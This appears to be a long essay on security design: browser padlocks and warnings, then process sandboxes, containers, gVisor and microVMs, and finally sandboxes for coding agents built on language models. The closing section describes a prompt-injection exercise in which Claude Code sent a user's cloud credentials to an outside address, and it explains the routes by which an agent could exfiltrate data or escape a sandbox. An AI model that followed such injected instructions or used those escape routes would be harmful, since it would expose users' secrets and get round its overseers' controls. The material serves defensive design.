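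A connection that passes every check leads to the server named in the address and keeps the data secret and unaltered on the way. It does not show that the server's operator is honest. A fraudster who registers bank-example.com can get a free certificate for that name within minutes, and the browser will show the same closed padlock as it does for the real bank. The connection also does not protect the data after it arrives, when the recipient may sell it or store it carelessly. According to course slides from the University of Washington (2020), a browser should show the padlock only when a page is safe from an attacker on the network, and few users understand this.

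### Laboratory studies, 1999 to 2009

Whitten and Tygar (1999), in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, examined PGP 5.0, a program for encrypting email, because its interface was good by ordinary standards. Their twelve participants were comfortable with email but knew little about security. According to Kafura (2009), in *Usability Studies*, a set of course slides, each participant had 90 minutes to send sensitive information about a political campaign to five other people. Wheeler (1999), in *PGP User Interface work at CMU*, a report from the conference where Whitten presented the results, says that four of the twelve sent the encrypted mail correctly and three sent the secret without encryption.

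Whitten and Tygar gave several reasons why security is harder to design for than other features. People sit down to send mail or download a program and want security to be in place while they do it, so they put off learning about it or assume it is working. A mistake may also be impossible to correct, because once a secret has been exposed, even briefly, nobody can be sure an attacker hasn't read it. Whitten and Tygar called this the barn door property, after the proverb about locking the barn door once the horse has gone.

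Even a good picture, such as PGP's keys and locks, could mislead users, because an ordinary key both locks and unlocks. In PGP, the recipient's public key encrypts a message and only the matching private key decrypts it. A user who trusts the picture may therefore expect to be able to read anything he has encrypted himself.

Twelve people are a small sample, and PGP users had to do more than browser users, because a browser handles the keys itself. But people still struggled with encrypted mail some fifteen years later. SC Magazine's *Modern PGP is unusable according to academic study* reports that researchers at Brigham Young University asked ten pairs of people to exchange it using Mailvelope, a more modern program, and only one pair succeeded.

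Browser indicators ask only that people look at them. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor’s New Security Indicators*, tested whether they do. They recruited 67 customers of one bank and gave them small tasks on the bank's website, such as finding out whether the number of pennies in an account balance was odd or even. Some participants used their own accounts, and others played the part of an invented customer. During the last three tasks, software on the laptop made the connection look increasingly suspicious:

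- It first removed the padlock and the other signs of HTTPS. No participant withheld a password.
- It then removed a picture that each customer had chosen for the bank to display at every login, as proof that the site was genuine. Of the 25 people using their own accounts at this stage, 23 typed their passwords anyway.
- Finally it replaced the password page with the full-page certificate warning from Internet Explorer 7. Only about a third of those using their own accounts went past it.

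Every participant saw the clues in the same order, so the study cannot separate the effect of the final warning page from that of the two clues before it. The study may also overstate how careless people are. Nine in ten participants were students, working on a university's laptop in a university building, and three prospective participants refused to sign the consent form because they worried about their banking data. Participants who played a role behaved less securely than those with their own money at stake, which casts some doubt on other studies that relied on role playing. Even with these limits, the results count against the padlock, because nobody in any group reacted when it was missing.

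Joshua Sunshine and colleagues compared certificate warnings in *Crying Wolf* (2009). They showed a different warning to each of five groups of 20 people, who were looking up information in their own bank accounts. With the Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7 warnings, 18 people in each group went on to the bank. With Firefox 3, which required several clicks to get past the warning, 11 did. With two warnings the researchers designed, 9 and 12 did. The Internet Explorer warning had stopped most of Schechter's participants who used their own accounts, so results from groups this small evidently depend a good deal on the set-up.

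Sunshine and his colleagues thought better wording would have a limited effect. They recommended that browsers block dangerous connections outright and stop showing warnings in harmless cases, so that users would have fewer decisions to make.

### Habituation and false alarms

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something people encounter repeatedly without consequence. Serge Egelman and colleagues asked users why they had disregarded browser warnings, and slides from the University of Washington (2019) quote some of their answers. One user said, "Oh, I always ignore those". Others mistook the warning for one they knew from work, and one reasoned that the site couldn't be very bad if the warning offered a way to proceed. In 2015 Bonnie Anderson and colleagues at Brigham Young University scanned the brains of people viewing repeated security warnings and found that activity in visual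 processing areas dropped sharply at the second viewing.

Repetition does not explain every failure. *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images* describes an experiment with bank pictures like those that Schechter and colleagues removed. It found that habituation, at least in the form tested, did not affect how well the pictures worked. This is plausible because few people notice when such a picture is missing.

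Someone who reads every warning carefully still faces a difficulty, known as the base-rate problem. Attacks are so rare that even an accurate warning will usually be a false alarm. Let *a* be the share of connections that an attacker intercepts, *h* the share of those attacks that trigger a warning, and *f* the share of safe connections that trigger one by mistake. The probability that a warning signals an attack is then

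P(attack | warning) = *ha* / (*ha* + *f*(1 − *a*)).

Suppose that attackers intercept 10 connections in a million and that the browser warns about all of them. Suppose it also warns about roughly 2,000 others because of an expired certificate or a similar fault. Then about one warning in 200 indicates an attack. Someone who sees one warning a week will see a real one about every four years, and someone who ignores them all will be right 99.5 per cent of the time.

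Better detection would not improve these figures, because the browser in the example already catches every attack. Removing nine-tenths of the faults would help, because 10 of the remaining 210 warnings would then be real, or about one in 21. At the original rate of 200 false alarms for every attack, turning back makes sense only if an attack would harm the user more than 200 times as much as an abandoned visit. That may well be true of a bank's site but probably not of a page of cinema times. Cormac Herley of Microsoft similarly argued in 2009 that users who reject security advice are often being sensible, because the burden of following it outweighs the benefit.

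The numbers in the example are invented, but the faults are common. In 2017, Mustafa Emre Acer and colleagues at Google studied a sample of more than 300 million certificate errors in Chrome and found that more than half came from the user's own device or network. For instance, a clock set to the wrong date makes a valid certificate look expired. Website owners could not fix these errors.

### What millions of real warnings showed

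*Alice in Warningland* (2013), by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, used data from ordinary browsing to test the impression, left by the laboratory studies, that warnings do not work. Chrome and Firefox recorded how users responded to more than 25 million warnings in May and June 2013. Users clicked through 70 per cent of Chrome's certificate warnings but only 33 per cent of Firefox's. In each browser, they clicked through no more than a quarter of the warnings that a site might contain malicious software or imitate another site to steal passwords.

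These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that everyone ignores warnings. Designers could also learn from the gap between the browsers. Getting past a certificate warning took three clicks in Firefox and one in Chrome. Firefox also remembered a user's decision about a site by default, so its users, unlike Chrome's, did not keep seeing the same false alarm. The two browsers may also have attracted different kinds of people. When Felt and colleagues later put a copy of Firefox's warning into Chrome, fewer people clicked through, but the copy closed only part of the gap.

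In 2015 Felt and colleagues tried to write a certificate warning that people would both understand and obey. They used plain language, made the button for turning back prominent and put the option to proceed behind a less obvious link. The share of people who turned back rose by nearly 30 percentage points, and Chrome adopted the design. But people understood the new warning little better than the old one, and the researchers said they had failed in their goal of improving comprehension.

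A warning can therefore change what people do without making them better judges of the danger. This helps users as long as the browser is usually right, but it also makes them turn back at false alarms. The field data cannot show how often that happened, because a browser records clicks but not whether an attacker was present.

Passive indicators also had little effect in the field. Browsers used to display a company's legal name beside the address if it had bought an "extended validation" certificate, for which the certificate authority checks the company's identity as well as its control of the domain name. *The Web's Identity Crisis*, by Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, reports a field experiment at Google many times larger than any earlier study of that indicator. In the experiment, most measures of users' behaviour did not change when Chrome stopped showing the company's name. Chrome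 moved the name out of the address bar in 2019.

### Encryption by default

Browser makers could ask users to make fewer decisions only if most websites offered encryption. In 2015 most did not, partly because certificates cost money and were awkward to install. That December, Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, opened to the public, offering free certificates that a server could obtain and renew automatically. The share of page visits in Chrome that used HTTPS rose from between 30 and 45 per cent in 2015 to between 95 and 99 per cent by about 2020, then levelled off, according to Google's own figures, summarised in *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025).

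As encryption became normal, browsers had less reason to mark encrypted pages and more reason to warn about unencrypted ones. From July 2018 Chrome put the words "Not secure" beside the address of every page that arrived over plain HTTP. In September 2023 it replaced the padlock with a symbol of two sliders that opens a site's settings. Google's reasons were that nearly all phishing sites now used HTTPS and so displayed the padlock, and that only 11 per cent of participants in its 2021 research understood precisely what the padlock meant. Felt and colleagues had surveyed 1,329 people in 2016 to find clearer symbols, but the confusion remained.

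Most people now get an encrypted connection without noticing any of this, which answers Whitten and Tygar's complaint about relying on users who have other things to do. This was possible because nearly everyone wants a connection that strangers cannot read or change. Whitten and Tygar also saw a limit to automation, which they thought might secure a communications channel but not decide which files a user wants to share and which to keep private. Users now often face that sort of decision in agents' approval prompts.

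### Chrome's question before an unencrypted page

The few per cent of traffic that still uses HTTP matters because an attacker needs only one unencrypted visit. Someone who controls a café's wireless network, for example, can answer a request for a harmless page with a malicious one. Users often never see that the connection was unencrypted, because many sites accept the first request over HTTP and immediately redirect the browser to HTTPS. The page that appears has no "Not secure" label, even though an attacker could have diverted the first request.

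In *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) list this as a weakness of the label and add that people may overlook it. They consider its most serious weakness to be that it appears only after the browser has connected and exposed the user's data. Whitten and Tygar had described the same problem 27 years earlier as the barn door property.

Chrome's remedy is to try HTTPS first and ask the user before connecting to a site that doesn't offer it. Google introduced this as an optional setting in 2022. It planned to turn the setting on for everyone in 2023 but postponed the change, according to Winaero's *Chrome 154 will show confirmation prompt for HTTP sites*. In October 2025, Google announced that it would turn the setting on for everyone in October 2026, and in April 2026 for the more than one billion people who had chosen Chrome's enhanced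 protection against dangerous sites.

About one page visit in fifty still used HTTP, and a warning at each one would have taught people to click through without reading. Chrome therefore warns users only when they visit an HTTP site that is new to them or that they haven't visited recently. It also doesn't warn about private addresses, such as the one for a home router's settings. Nobody uniquely owns such an address, so no public authority can certify it, and only an attacker on the same local network could interfere. In a trial with a small share of users, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95 per cent of users saw fewer than three.

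The change shipped roughly on schedule. IT之家's *谷歌 Chrome 154 浏览器发布* reported that Chrome 154 came out on 22 September 2026 with the warning on by default, and on 21 October Google said it had extended the protection to all users. Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026) reports early figures showing that nearly 95 per cent of desktop users see no warning in a given week and fewer than one per cent see three or more. Warnings are rarer on phones. Once a user has accepted a site, Chrome does not show the warning again unless at least two weeks pass without a visit.

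Some people will see more of these warnings than average. ITmedia's *Chromeで「HTTPサイトにつなぐと警告」が標準に* (2026) points out that a company's internal site may still trigger the warning if it has an ordinary domain name. Employees who use several old internal systems could see the warning so often that they stop paying attention to it, which Google tried to avoid.

The software developer Dave Winer objected to having to convert old websites to HTTPS. In *Let me say this* (2026), on his blog Scripting News, he explained that converting an archive is laborious because everything a page includes must also come over HTTPS, as must everything those items include. He saw no reason to spend a year on this for historic pages that few people visit and contain nothing secret. After the change, he wrote on the blog in *Wednesday, December 2, 2026* (2026) that Chrome's warning was strictly true but deceptive,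 because it left out that the site itself was secure.

Winer is right that the warning is about the connection and not the site, and many readers will probably miss the distinction. But even readers of a harmless archive are at risk, since an attacker on the network can replace the page with something else. His complaint about the work required of site owners is stronger. The owner of an old site has to add encryption or lose visitors, although hardly any of those visitors would ever have been attacked.

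The base-rate problem remains because Chrome shows its prompt at every unfamiliar HTTP site, whether or not anyone is interfering with the connection. Nearly all the prompts will therefore concern visits that would have been safe. Showing fewer prompts gives people less chance to get used to them, but does not make any given prompt more likely to coincide with an attack. Google's early figures show only how often people see the prompt, not how they respond to it.

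Browser makers can also create new false alarms while improving security. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, from 15 March 2027 the browser will show a full-page warning at any site whose certificate depends on an authority that uses a type of signing key called ECDSA P-256. Google wants to move the web towards cryptography that quantum computers cannot break. If a website's operator does not replace its certificate in time, visitors will see the warning even when there is no attacker.

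## How process sandboxes, containers and virtual machines came to isolate code, 1999 to 2022

Confinement works whether or not the user is paying attention, unlike a browser's notices. Between 1999 and 2022, engineers brought it to ordinary computers in several forms, ranging from operating system rules for a single program to virtual machines that start in a fraction of a second.

The easiest way to compare process sandboxes, containers and virtual machines is to follow one request through each. Suppose Ana runs a program that should work only in her folder /home/ana/project. Because of a bug or tampering, the program tries to open /home/ana/key, the private key she uses to log in to other computers. On an ordinary Linux machine, opening the file takes four steps.

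1. The program puts the number of the "open" operation in one of the processor's registers. In another register it puts the address in memory at which the file's name begins.
2. It executes a special instruction that switches the processor to supervisor mode and jumps into the kernel. A request of this kind is a system call.
3. The kernel follows the path from folder to folder and checks whether Ana may read the file.
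4. She may, so the kernel returns a file descriptor, a small number that the program quotes whenever it reads from the open file.

The kernel checks Ana's permissions, not the program's, so the program gets the key. Each kind of isolation changes one or more of these steps.

### Rules for a single process

Linux gained seccomp, which restricts the system calls a process can make, in 2005. It checks each call before the kernel starts to carry it out. The first version allowed a process only four system calls, enough to read and write files that were already open and then exit. Since 2012 programmers have been able to supply a filter, a short program that the kernel runs at every system call to decide whether to allow it.

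The filter receives the system call's number and the contents of the registers. For an open call, one register holds only the address of the file's name, and the filter cannot read memory at that address. It can therefore stop Ana's program from opening all files, but it cannot block the key file while allowing the project files.

Few programs can run under a very strict filter. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) report in *Firecracker*, a paper on a system Amazon built, that even a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls and a typical installation of Ubuntu Linux needs 224. The list of calls also changes. In 2019 Linux added io_uring, which lets programs place requests in a queue, including requests to open files. A seccomp filter can block io_uring entirely but does not check the queued requests individually.

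Landlock, added to Linux in 2021, acts at step 3. A program passes the kernel a list of the folders it needs and the operations it will perform in them, then gives up access to the rest. The restriction also applies to any program it starts, and neither program can remove it. A small launcher could therefore keep access to /home/ana/project, give up everything else and start Ana's program. The kernel would then block Ana's program from opening the key, even though Ana herself may read it.

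Landlock can restrict only the operations that its designers included. Until 2023, a program that Landlock barred from writing to a file could still empty it if the program's user had permission, because Linux treats shortening a file as a separate operation from writing to it. The first version did not restrict network connections either.

Apple's Seatbelt, part of its Mac operating system since 2007, also acts at step 3 but covers more. A profile, a text file of rules, lists the files, network connections and system services that a program may use. Ana's profile could refuse all file access except to the system's libraries and the project folder. Apple uses Seatbelt to confine apps from its App Store, but it has published little about the profile language and has deprecated sandbox-exec, the command that applies a profile.

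All three mechanisms work without a second operating system and use almost no memory. Most of the effort goes into writing rules and finding out why a program no longer works. However, Ana has to rely on the rules and on the kernel. Her program still calls the kernel that controls access to the key, and a flaw in any part of the kernel that remains reachable may let the program bypass the rules. If the program can communicate with a background service that runs without restrictions, that service might also open the key on its behalf.

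### Containers

A Linux container combines several kernel features. Namespaces give it a separate view of files, network interfaces and running processes. Control groups limit how much memory and processor time it may use. Linux added its first namespace in 2002 and control groups in 2008, and in 2013 Docker packaged them in a form that ordinary programmers could use.

If Ana's program runs in a container, the kernel starts step 3 at the container's own root folder, which holds the program's libraries and whatever Ana has added, such as the project folder. There is no /home/ana/key under that folder, so the program gets the error "no such file". Ana doesn't have to list everything the program must not touch, because the program can find only what is in the container. Control groups aren't involved in opening files, but they stop the program from using up the machine's resources, something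 Java's security manager could not do.

Containers add little run-time overhead because the kernel does the same work as it would without them. Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *The True Cost of Containing*, found that opening and closing a file on a 16-core server took 2.04 microseconds outside a container and 2.40 inside one. Creating and destroying a container took about a second.

Containers are weak because they share the host's kernel. Young and colleagues put the kernel's attack surface at more than 300 system calls and note that containers still share any resource that lacks a namespace. Agache and colleagues cite two flaws from 2017 and 2018 in /proc, a set of files in which Linux publishes information about running processes. They consider the seccomp filter the most important boundary around a container, but object to the tradeoff operators face when using it, since blocking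 a system call removes a possible way to escape the container but may also break a program.

In March 2022 the developer Max Kellermann disclosed Dirty Pipe, a flaw in the Linux kernel that let a process alter files it had permission only to read. Mounting a folder read-only did not prevent this, because the flaw was in the kernel that enforced the restriction. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, concludes that a single kernel vulnerability is enough to let a program escape a container. This is true if the flaw is serious and the program can reach it, but a good filter blocks access to many flaws.

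### gVisor

Google released gVisor in 2018 to keep programs away from the host's kernel without giving each one a full virtual machine. Its main part is the Sentry, an ordinary program that does much of what a Linux kernel does. The design that Young and colleagues studied handled a request to open a file as follows.

1. The confined program makes its system call, and gVisor diverts it to the Sentry.
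2. If the file belongs to one of the file systems that the Sentry keeps in memory, the Sentry opens it without outside help.
3. If the file is on the host's disk, the Sentry asks the Gofer, a helper process that runs outside the sandbox and serves only the container's files. The Gofer opens the file and passes back a descriptor.
4. When the program reads the file, the Sentry uses that descriptor to read from the host.

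The key is not among the container's files, so the Gofer cannot open it. The Sentry offered programs 211 of Linux's 319 system calls but needed only 55 of the host's calls to do so. A seccomp filter blocked the rest, including those for opening files and creating network sockets, which gVisor's engineers had identified as common routes of attack. If Ana's program exploited a mistake in the Sentry and took it over, it would therefore need a second flaw to reach the key, either in the Gofer or in the part of the host's kernel behind those 55 calls. This design limited compatibility because programs could not use the other 108 Linux calls.

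How much gVisor slowed a request depended on which components had to handle it. Young and colleagues timed three versions of a simple call that returns the time of day. In gVisor's more common mode, the call took 0.63 microseconds when the Sentry handled it alone, 5.96 when the Sentry had to call the host, and 45.5 when it had to call the Gofer, compared with 0.29 in an ordinary container. Opening and closing a file through the Gofer took 518 microseconds, 216 times as long as in an ordinary container. When the file was in the Sentry's own memory, it took about 12 times as long as in an ordinary container. At these speeds, opening and closing 10,000 small files would take about five seconds through the Gofer and a fortieth of a second in an ordinary container.

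Most programs do more than open files. Young and colleagues found that loading popular Python modules from the host usually took two to four times as long in gVisor as in a container, and that large downloads took 2.8 times as long. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, intercepting system calls mainly slows programs that make many of them, such as fast databases. Programs that encode video spend most of their time computing and make few calls, so they slow down less.

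These measurements are from 2019, and gVisor has become faster. A gVisor report (2021) on its use at Ant, a Chinese financial technology company, put the overhead of intercepting a system call at about 800 nanoseconds, compared with about 70 for a call made directly to Linux. *Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023) describes a method that reduces this overhead by overwriting common system-call instructions in the running program with a jump to gVisor's own code.

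File access changed more fundamentally. Ranjan (2023) explains in *Faster filesystem access with Directfs* that the Gofer now gives the sandbox a descriptor for each of the container's folders at the start, and the sandbox opens the files inside them itself. Typical workloads took 12 per cent less time. To allow this, the developers had to let the sandbox use a host call for opening files, which the 2019 design ruled out. Ranjan maintains that the change does not compromise security, but acknowledges that gVisor now depends less on its call filter and more on Linux's own separation of file systems. An attacker who takes over the Sentry can now reach more of the host's kernel than before.

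### Making x86 processors run virtual machines

A virtual machine goes further than gVisor by giving the program its own complete kernel. This was difficult for decades on x86, the processor family in most personal computers and servers, because x86 did not meet Popek and Goldberg's condition that every sensitive instruction must trap when a guest executes it in user mode.

Adams and Agesen, in *A Comparison of Software and Hardware Techniques for x86 Virtualization* (2006), give the example of the instruction popf, which sets several status bits at once, including one that controls whether devices may interrupt the processor. In supervisor mode popf changes that bit, but in user mode the processor leaves it alone and continues without a trap. A guest kernel running in user mode could therefore try to turn interrupts off without the monitor detecting it, and an interrupt might then arrive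 during work that the guest kernel had meant to protect. Any program could also read the current privilege level from another x86 register, so a guest kernel could discover that it was not in supervisor mode.

VMware, an American software company, solved the problem with binary translation. Marty (2014), in slides on Adams and Agesen's paper, dates its first product to 1999 and calls it the first to virtualise x86. The monitor rewrites the guest kernel's instructions shortly before they run:

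1. The translator reads the next few instructions, stopping after 12 or, more often, at a jump to another part of the code.
2. It copies harmless instructions unchanged. In place of popf it writes instructions that update the monitor's record of the virtual machine's interrupt bit.
3. It stores the result and runs it. When the guest kernel returns to the same code, the monitor uses the stored translation.

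Ordinary programs inside the virtual machine need no translation and run directly on the processor. Running translated code can be faster than trapping. On a Pentium 4, Adams and Agesen measured 2,030 processor cycles to trap and emulate an instruction that reads a clock, and 216 to run the translated version.

Intel and AMD then introduced their first hardware support for virtualization in 2005 and 2006, according to EPFL Graph Search, a reference site of the Swiss university EPFL. It gives the processor a guest mode, in which a guest kernel can run at its usual privilege level while the popf instruction changes only the guest's own copy of the interrupt bit. The processor saves the guest's state and returns control to the monitor when an event occurs that the monitor has specified in advance. This made trap and emulate possible on x86.

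At first the new hardware was often slower than translation. Adams and Agesen timed the compilation of a Linux kernel at 265 seconds on a bare machine, 393 with binary translation and 484 with hardware support. The hardware did not yet help with page tables, the kernel's maps of memory, so control passed to the monitor each time the guest changed one. Both worked for VMware, and they noted that they were comparing a mature product with a new, experimental monitor. With either method, programs that mainly computed ran about 5 per cent slower than on a bare machine. Later processors handled page tables themselves, which removed most of the disadvantage.

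Their test also shows how much a monitor depends on processor details. VMware's translator used a feature called segmentation to keep the guest out of the monitor's memory, but the Intel processor in the test did not enforce segment limits in 64-bit mode. They acknowledged that the translating monitor failed Popek and Goldberg's safety requirement on that machine. It still ran the benchmarks normally, so the results alone would not have revealed the failure.

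### What a full virtual machine trusts

Virtual machines on Linux commonly use KVM and QEMU together. KVM, part of the host's kernel, operates the processor's guest mode, and QEMU, an ordinary program, simulates the disk, network card and other devices.

When Ana's program requests /home/ana/key inside such a machine, the guest kernel carries out all four steps using its own file system. If it needs data from the disk, it requests a numbered block from the simulated disk. The processor then leaves guest mode, and QEMU reads the matching part of a large file on the host that holds the whole virtual disk. The host receives only block numbers, not file names. Even if Ana's program takes complete control of the guest kernel, it cannot request a file outside the virtual disk unless Ana has shared a folder with the virtual machine.

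The guest kernel can therefore contain many bugs without endangering the host. The boundary depends instead on the processor, KVM and QEMU. Agache and colleagues report that QEMU has more than 1.4 million lines of code, compared with 120,000 in KVM, and simulates more than 40 devices, most of which a server never needs. In May 2015 the security company CrowdStrike disclosed VENOM, a flaw in QEMU's simulated floppy-disk controller that could let a program break out of a virtual machine. Turning off the virtual floppy drive did not always remove the danger, since the faulty code could remain active.

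Full virtual machines usually take seconds to start. Agache and colleagues measured about 131 megabytes of overhead for each one that ran under QEMU, beyond the guest's own memory. This overhead matters mainly to companies that want to run thousands of virtual machines on a server.

### Firecracker and other microVMs

Amazon had this problem with Lambda, a service that runs short programs for customers and charges for the time they take. It first ran each customer's programs in containers inside a virtual machine reserved for that customer. A server with a terabyte of memory could hold about 8,000 programs of 128 megabytes each, but giving each program its own QEMU virtual machine would have taken roughly another terabyte of memory in overhead.

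In 2018 Amazon released Firecracker, which keeps KVM but replaces QEMU with about 50,000 lines of code. Amazon wrote it in Rust, which rules out many common errors in handling memory. Firecracker simulates only a disk, a network card, a serial port and a minimal keyboard controller. It cannot run Windows.

If Ana's program tries to open the key inside a microVM, the request takes the same route as in a full virtual machine, with Firecracker in place of QEMU. Firecracker's designers considered letting guests open the host's files directly for convenience, but chose a simulated disk because file system code is large and complex. The simulated disk serves only numbered blocks, which keeps most of that code out of the guest's reach.

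The microVM still relies on the host's kernel for disk and network access. Agache and colleagues cite a study by Yiwen Li and others that found only 3 per cent of kernel bugs in the most frequently used code, and say that, in their experience, a virtual machine monitor mostly uses that code. This is reassuring if the monitor works as intended, but a program that had taken over Firecracker could call on rarer parts of the kernel. Amazon therefore starts each Firecracker process in a sandbox called the jailer, which uses namespaces, an almost empty folder and a seccomp filter that allows 24 system calls. An attacker would have to break through the virtual machine and then through something like a strict container.

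Agache and colleagues report that a microVM starts running a customer's code in less than 125 milliseconds, or about 150 with the settings used in production. Each microVM had a memory overhead of about 3 megabytes, so 8,000 of them would need 24 gigabytes more rather than a terabyte. This overhead excludes the memory that each guest kernel takes from its microVM's own allotment. Even 125 milliseconds is too long for some customers to wait, so Lambda keeps a few microVMs ready. The average number it needs is the rate of new requests multiplied by the start-up time. At eight requests a second, one microVM is enough, but Lambda would need 16 virtual machines if each took two seconds to start.

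Firecracker was slower at moving data. In 2020 it handled about 13,000 small disk reads a second on hardware capable of 340,000, and its network connection carried about 15 gigabits a second, compared with 44 on the host. Amazon's own engineers reported these figures and published their scripts and data so that others could repeat the tests.

Despite its small size and carefully chosen language, Firecracker had a memory error in an optional device that lets a guest communicate with its host, which Amazon fixed in late 2019. A microVM also does not separate successive runs of the same program. Lambda reuses each microVM for up to 12 hours, so data that one run leaves in memory may still be there for the next, contrary to Lampson's rule that a confined program should keep nothing between calls.

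### Leaks through the processor

All of these mechanisms assume that the processor keeps separate memory separate. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two families of processor flaws. A program could exploit them to infer data it had no permission to read, using traces left in the processor. L1 Terminal Fault, disclosed that August, could expose data across the boundary of a virtual machine. If Ana's key was in memory at the time, a hostile program might recover it without requesting access to the file.

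These are covert channels of the kind Lampson described, except that the program whose data leaks does not have to cooperate. They let an attacker read data but not change it. Agache and colleagues concluded that no single layer could prevent all the attacks known in 2020. Amazon updated its kernels, stopped virtual machines from sharing identical pages of memory, and turned off hyperthreading, which lets two programs use one processor core at the same time. Firecracker itself does not protect against leaks through power consumption or temperature.

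A program can extract little this way if it runs alone on a machine that holds no secrets. The risk is greatest on rented servers, where different customers' programs share a machine.

### Choosing a boundary

*Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* places containers, gVisor and Firecracker on a spectrum by how much work they move out of the host's kernel. This order is a fair guide to how well each resists an attacker who tries to exploit that kernel, though a badly configured virtual machine may still be weaker than a well-configured container.

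A set of rules such as a Seatbelt profile does not fit on the same scale. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) argues that Seatbelt can be compared with a microVM only under a stated threat model. If Ana fears a program that exploits flaws in the kernel, a microVM is the better choice, because the program would be attacking a guest kernel that protects nothing of hers. If she fears a program that deletes files by mistake, a Seatbelt profile that exposes one folder protects her better than a microVM with which she has shared her whole home folder, since the microVM will carry out every deletion there. Sharing only one folder with the microVM would protect her against both dangers, but she would have to run a second operating system.

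No mechanism in the table prevents a program from misusing files and connections that its user has given it.

| Mechanism | Shared with the host | What must be correct | Typical cost | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seccomp | Kernel, files, processor | The filter and all kernel code behind the permitted calls | A short check at every system call | Which file a program opens |
| Landlock and Seatbelt | Kernel, files, processor | The rules and all kernel code within reach | Little running time; effort to write the rules | Kernel flaws; operations the rules omit; help from unrestricted services |
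| Container | Kernel, processor, mounted folders | The host's kernel and the container's settings | Opening a file: 2.4 microseconds against 2.0; about a second to create and destroy | Kernel flaws; resources without a namespace |
| gVisor | Processor, mounted folders, a reduced part of the kernel | The Sentry; if it fails, the Gofer, the call filter and the kernel code behind it | In 2019, simple calls 2.2 times slower and file opening 12 to 216 times slower | Programs that need unsupported calls; processor leaks |
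| Full virtual machine (KVM and QEMU) | Processor, any shared folders, the kernel indirectly | The processor, KVM and QEMU's simulated devices | Seconds to start; about 131 megabytes each | Processor leaks; damage inside the virtual machine |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Processor, the kernel indirectly | The processor, KVM and Firecracker; if Firecracker fails, the jailer and the kernel code it leaves within reach | 125 to 150 milliseconds to start; about 3 megabytes each; slower disk and network | Processor leaks; data left over between runs; software that needs other devices |

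## Sandboxes for language-model agents since 2023

A coding agent built on a language model can write a program and run it seconds later, before anyone has read it. Servers that accepted mobile agents in the 1990s also ran unreviewed code, but a coding agent often runs on its user's computer, under the user's account. In 2023 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, released Code Interpreter, which instead ran the model's programs on OpenAI's servers, in a sandbox without internet access. Programmers also wanted agents that could work on their own files. In 2025 OpenAI released Codex and its competitor Anthropic released Claude Code, both of which can run commands on a programmer's laptop.

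### Treating the agent as hostile

Such an agent can do damage without any attacker. It may misread a request and delete the wrong folder. It may also try to install a software package whose name it has made up. Attackers can publish malware under names that models tend to invent, so the agent may install it by mistake.

Prompt injection can reach an agent through its user as well as through a web page. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and it did so in 24 of 25 runs. The researcher tested only one prompt, so the figure does not measure how often such tricks work. A filter that looks for instructions the user did not give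 would have missed the attack, because the user supplied the prompt. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network connections would have helped.

Prasakis therefore ignores the cause in the threat model for SideKernel, his microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs. He assumes that the agent is hostile and controls everything inside the sandbox. The Air Force panel of 1972 made a similar assumption about users. A designer who assumes hostility doesn't have to predict what a model will do, but must treat all data inside the sandbox as under the control of a hostile agent, including data the agent needs for its work.

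In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to agents that manage a user's mail, calendar and files. They compare the language model to an untrusted user, the tools it calls to system calls, and the software that runs those calls to a kernel. They examined four popular agents of this type, including OpenClaw and a version that runs inside a protective wrapper, and found that several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. In all four, the code that checked access to files had the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. An attacker who takes over the text-processing code can therefore interfere with the access checks, which violates Anderson's requirement that the checking mechanism be tamper-proof. Written security instructions to the model are even weaker, because later text can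 override them.

### Why a sandbox needs both boundaries

The host boundary protects the rest of the computer from the agent. The network boundary has to stop the agent from sending out the data in the sandbox or attacking other people's machines, and it also has to limit what outsiders can send in.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the network and host boundaries depend on each other. An agent that can read the user's private login key can send it to an attacker if there is no network boundary. Without a host boundary, the agent can add a line to the startup file that the user's terminal runs whenever it opens, and that line then runs outside the sandbox with full network access.

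### How a local sandbox runs a command

Anthropic published its sandbox-runtime as open-source software in October 2025. It uses Seatbelt on a Mac and, on Linux, bubblewrap, a small program that gives a command its own namespaces, as a container does. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes what happens when the agent runs a command with the sandbox on:

1. Claude Code works out which folders the command may write to. By default these are the folder the agent is working in, a temporary folder and any others the user has added.
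2. It starts the command inside the sandbox. The same limits apply to every program that the command starts.
3. When one of these programs tries to write to a file, the operating system refuses unless the file is in a writable folder. Even there, some files remain off limits, including terminal startup files, Claude Code's own settings, and scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically.
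4. When a program tries to connect to the internet, it has no direct route. It can reach only a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on its behalf.
5. The proxy compares the name of the requested site with an allowlist, which is a list of permitted destinations with everything else refused. The list starts empty. In the ordinary mode Claude Code asks the user about a site that isn't on it, but the user or an administrator can make the proxy refuse such sites without asking.
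6. If the name is on the list, the proxy looks up its address. It refuses to connect if the name leads only to the user's own machine or to certain other local addresses, such as the one where cloud servers obtain their credentials.

Step 3 protects files that trusted programs load. If the agent could change a Git script, the user's next use of Git might run the agent's code outside the sandbox. Settings files can be just as dangerous. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let a downloaded project run code before the user had agreed to trust it. In the simplest case, the project's settings contained a command that Claude Code ran as it started. Anthropic changed Claude Code to read such settings only after the user had accepted the project.

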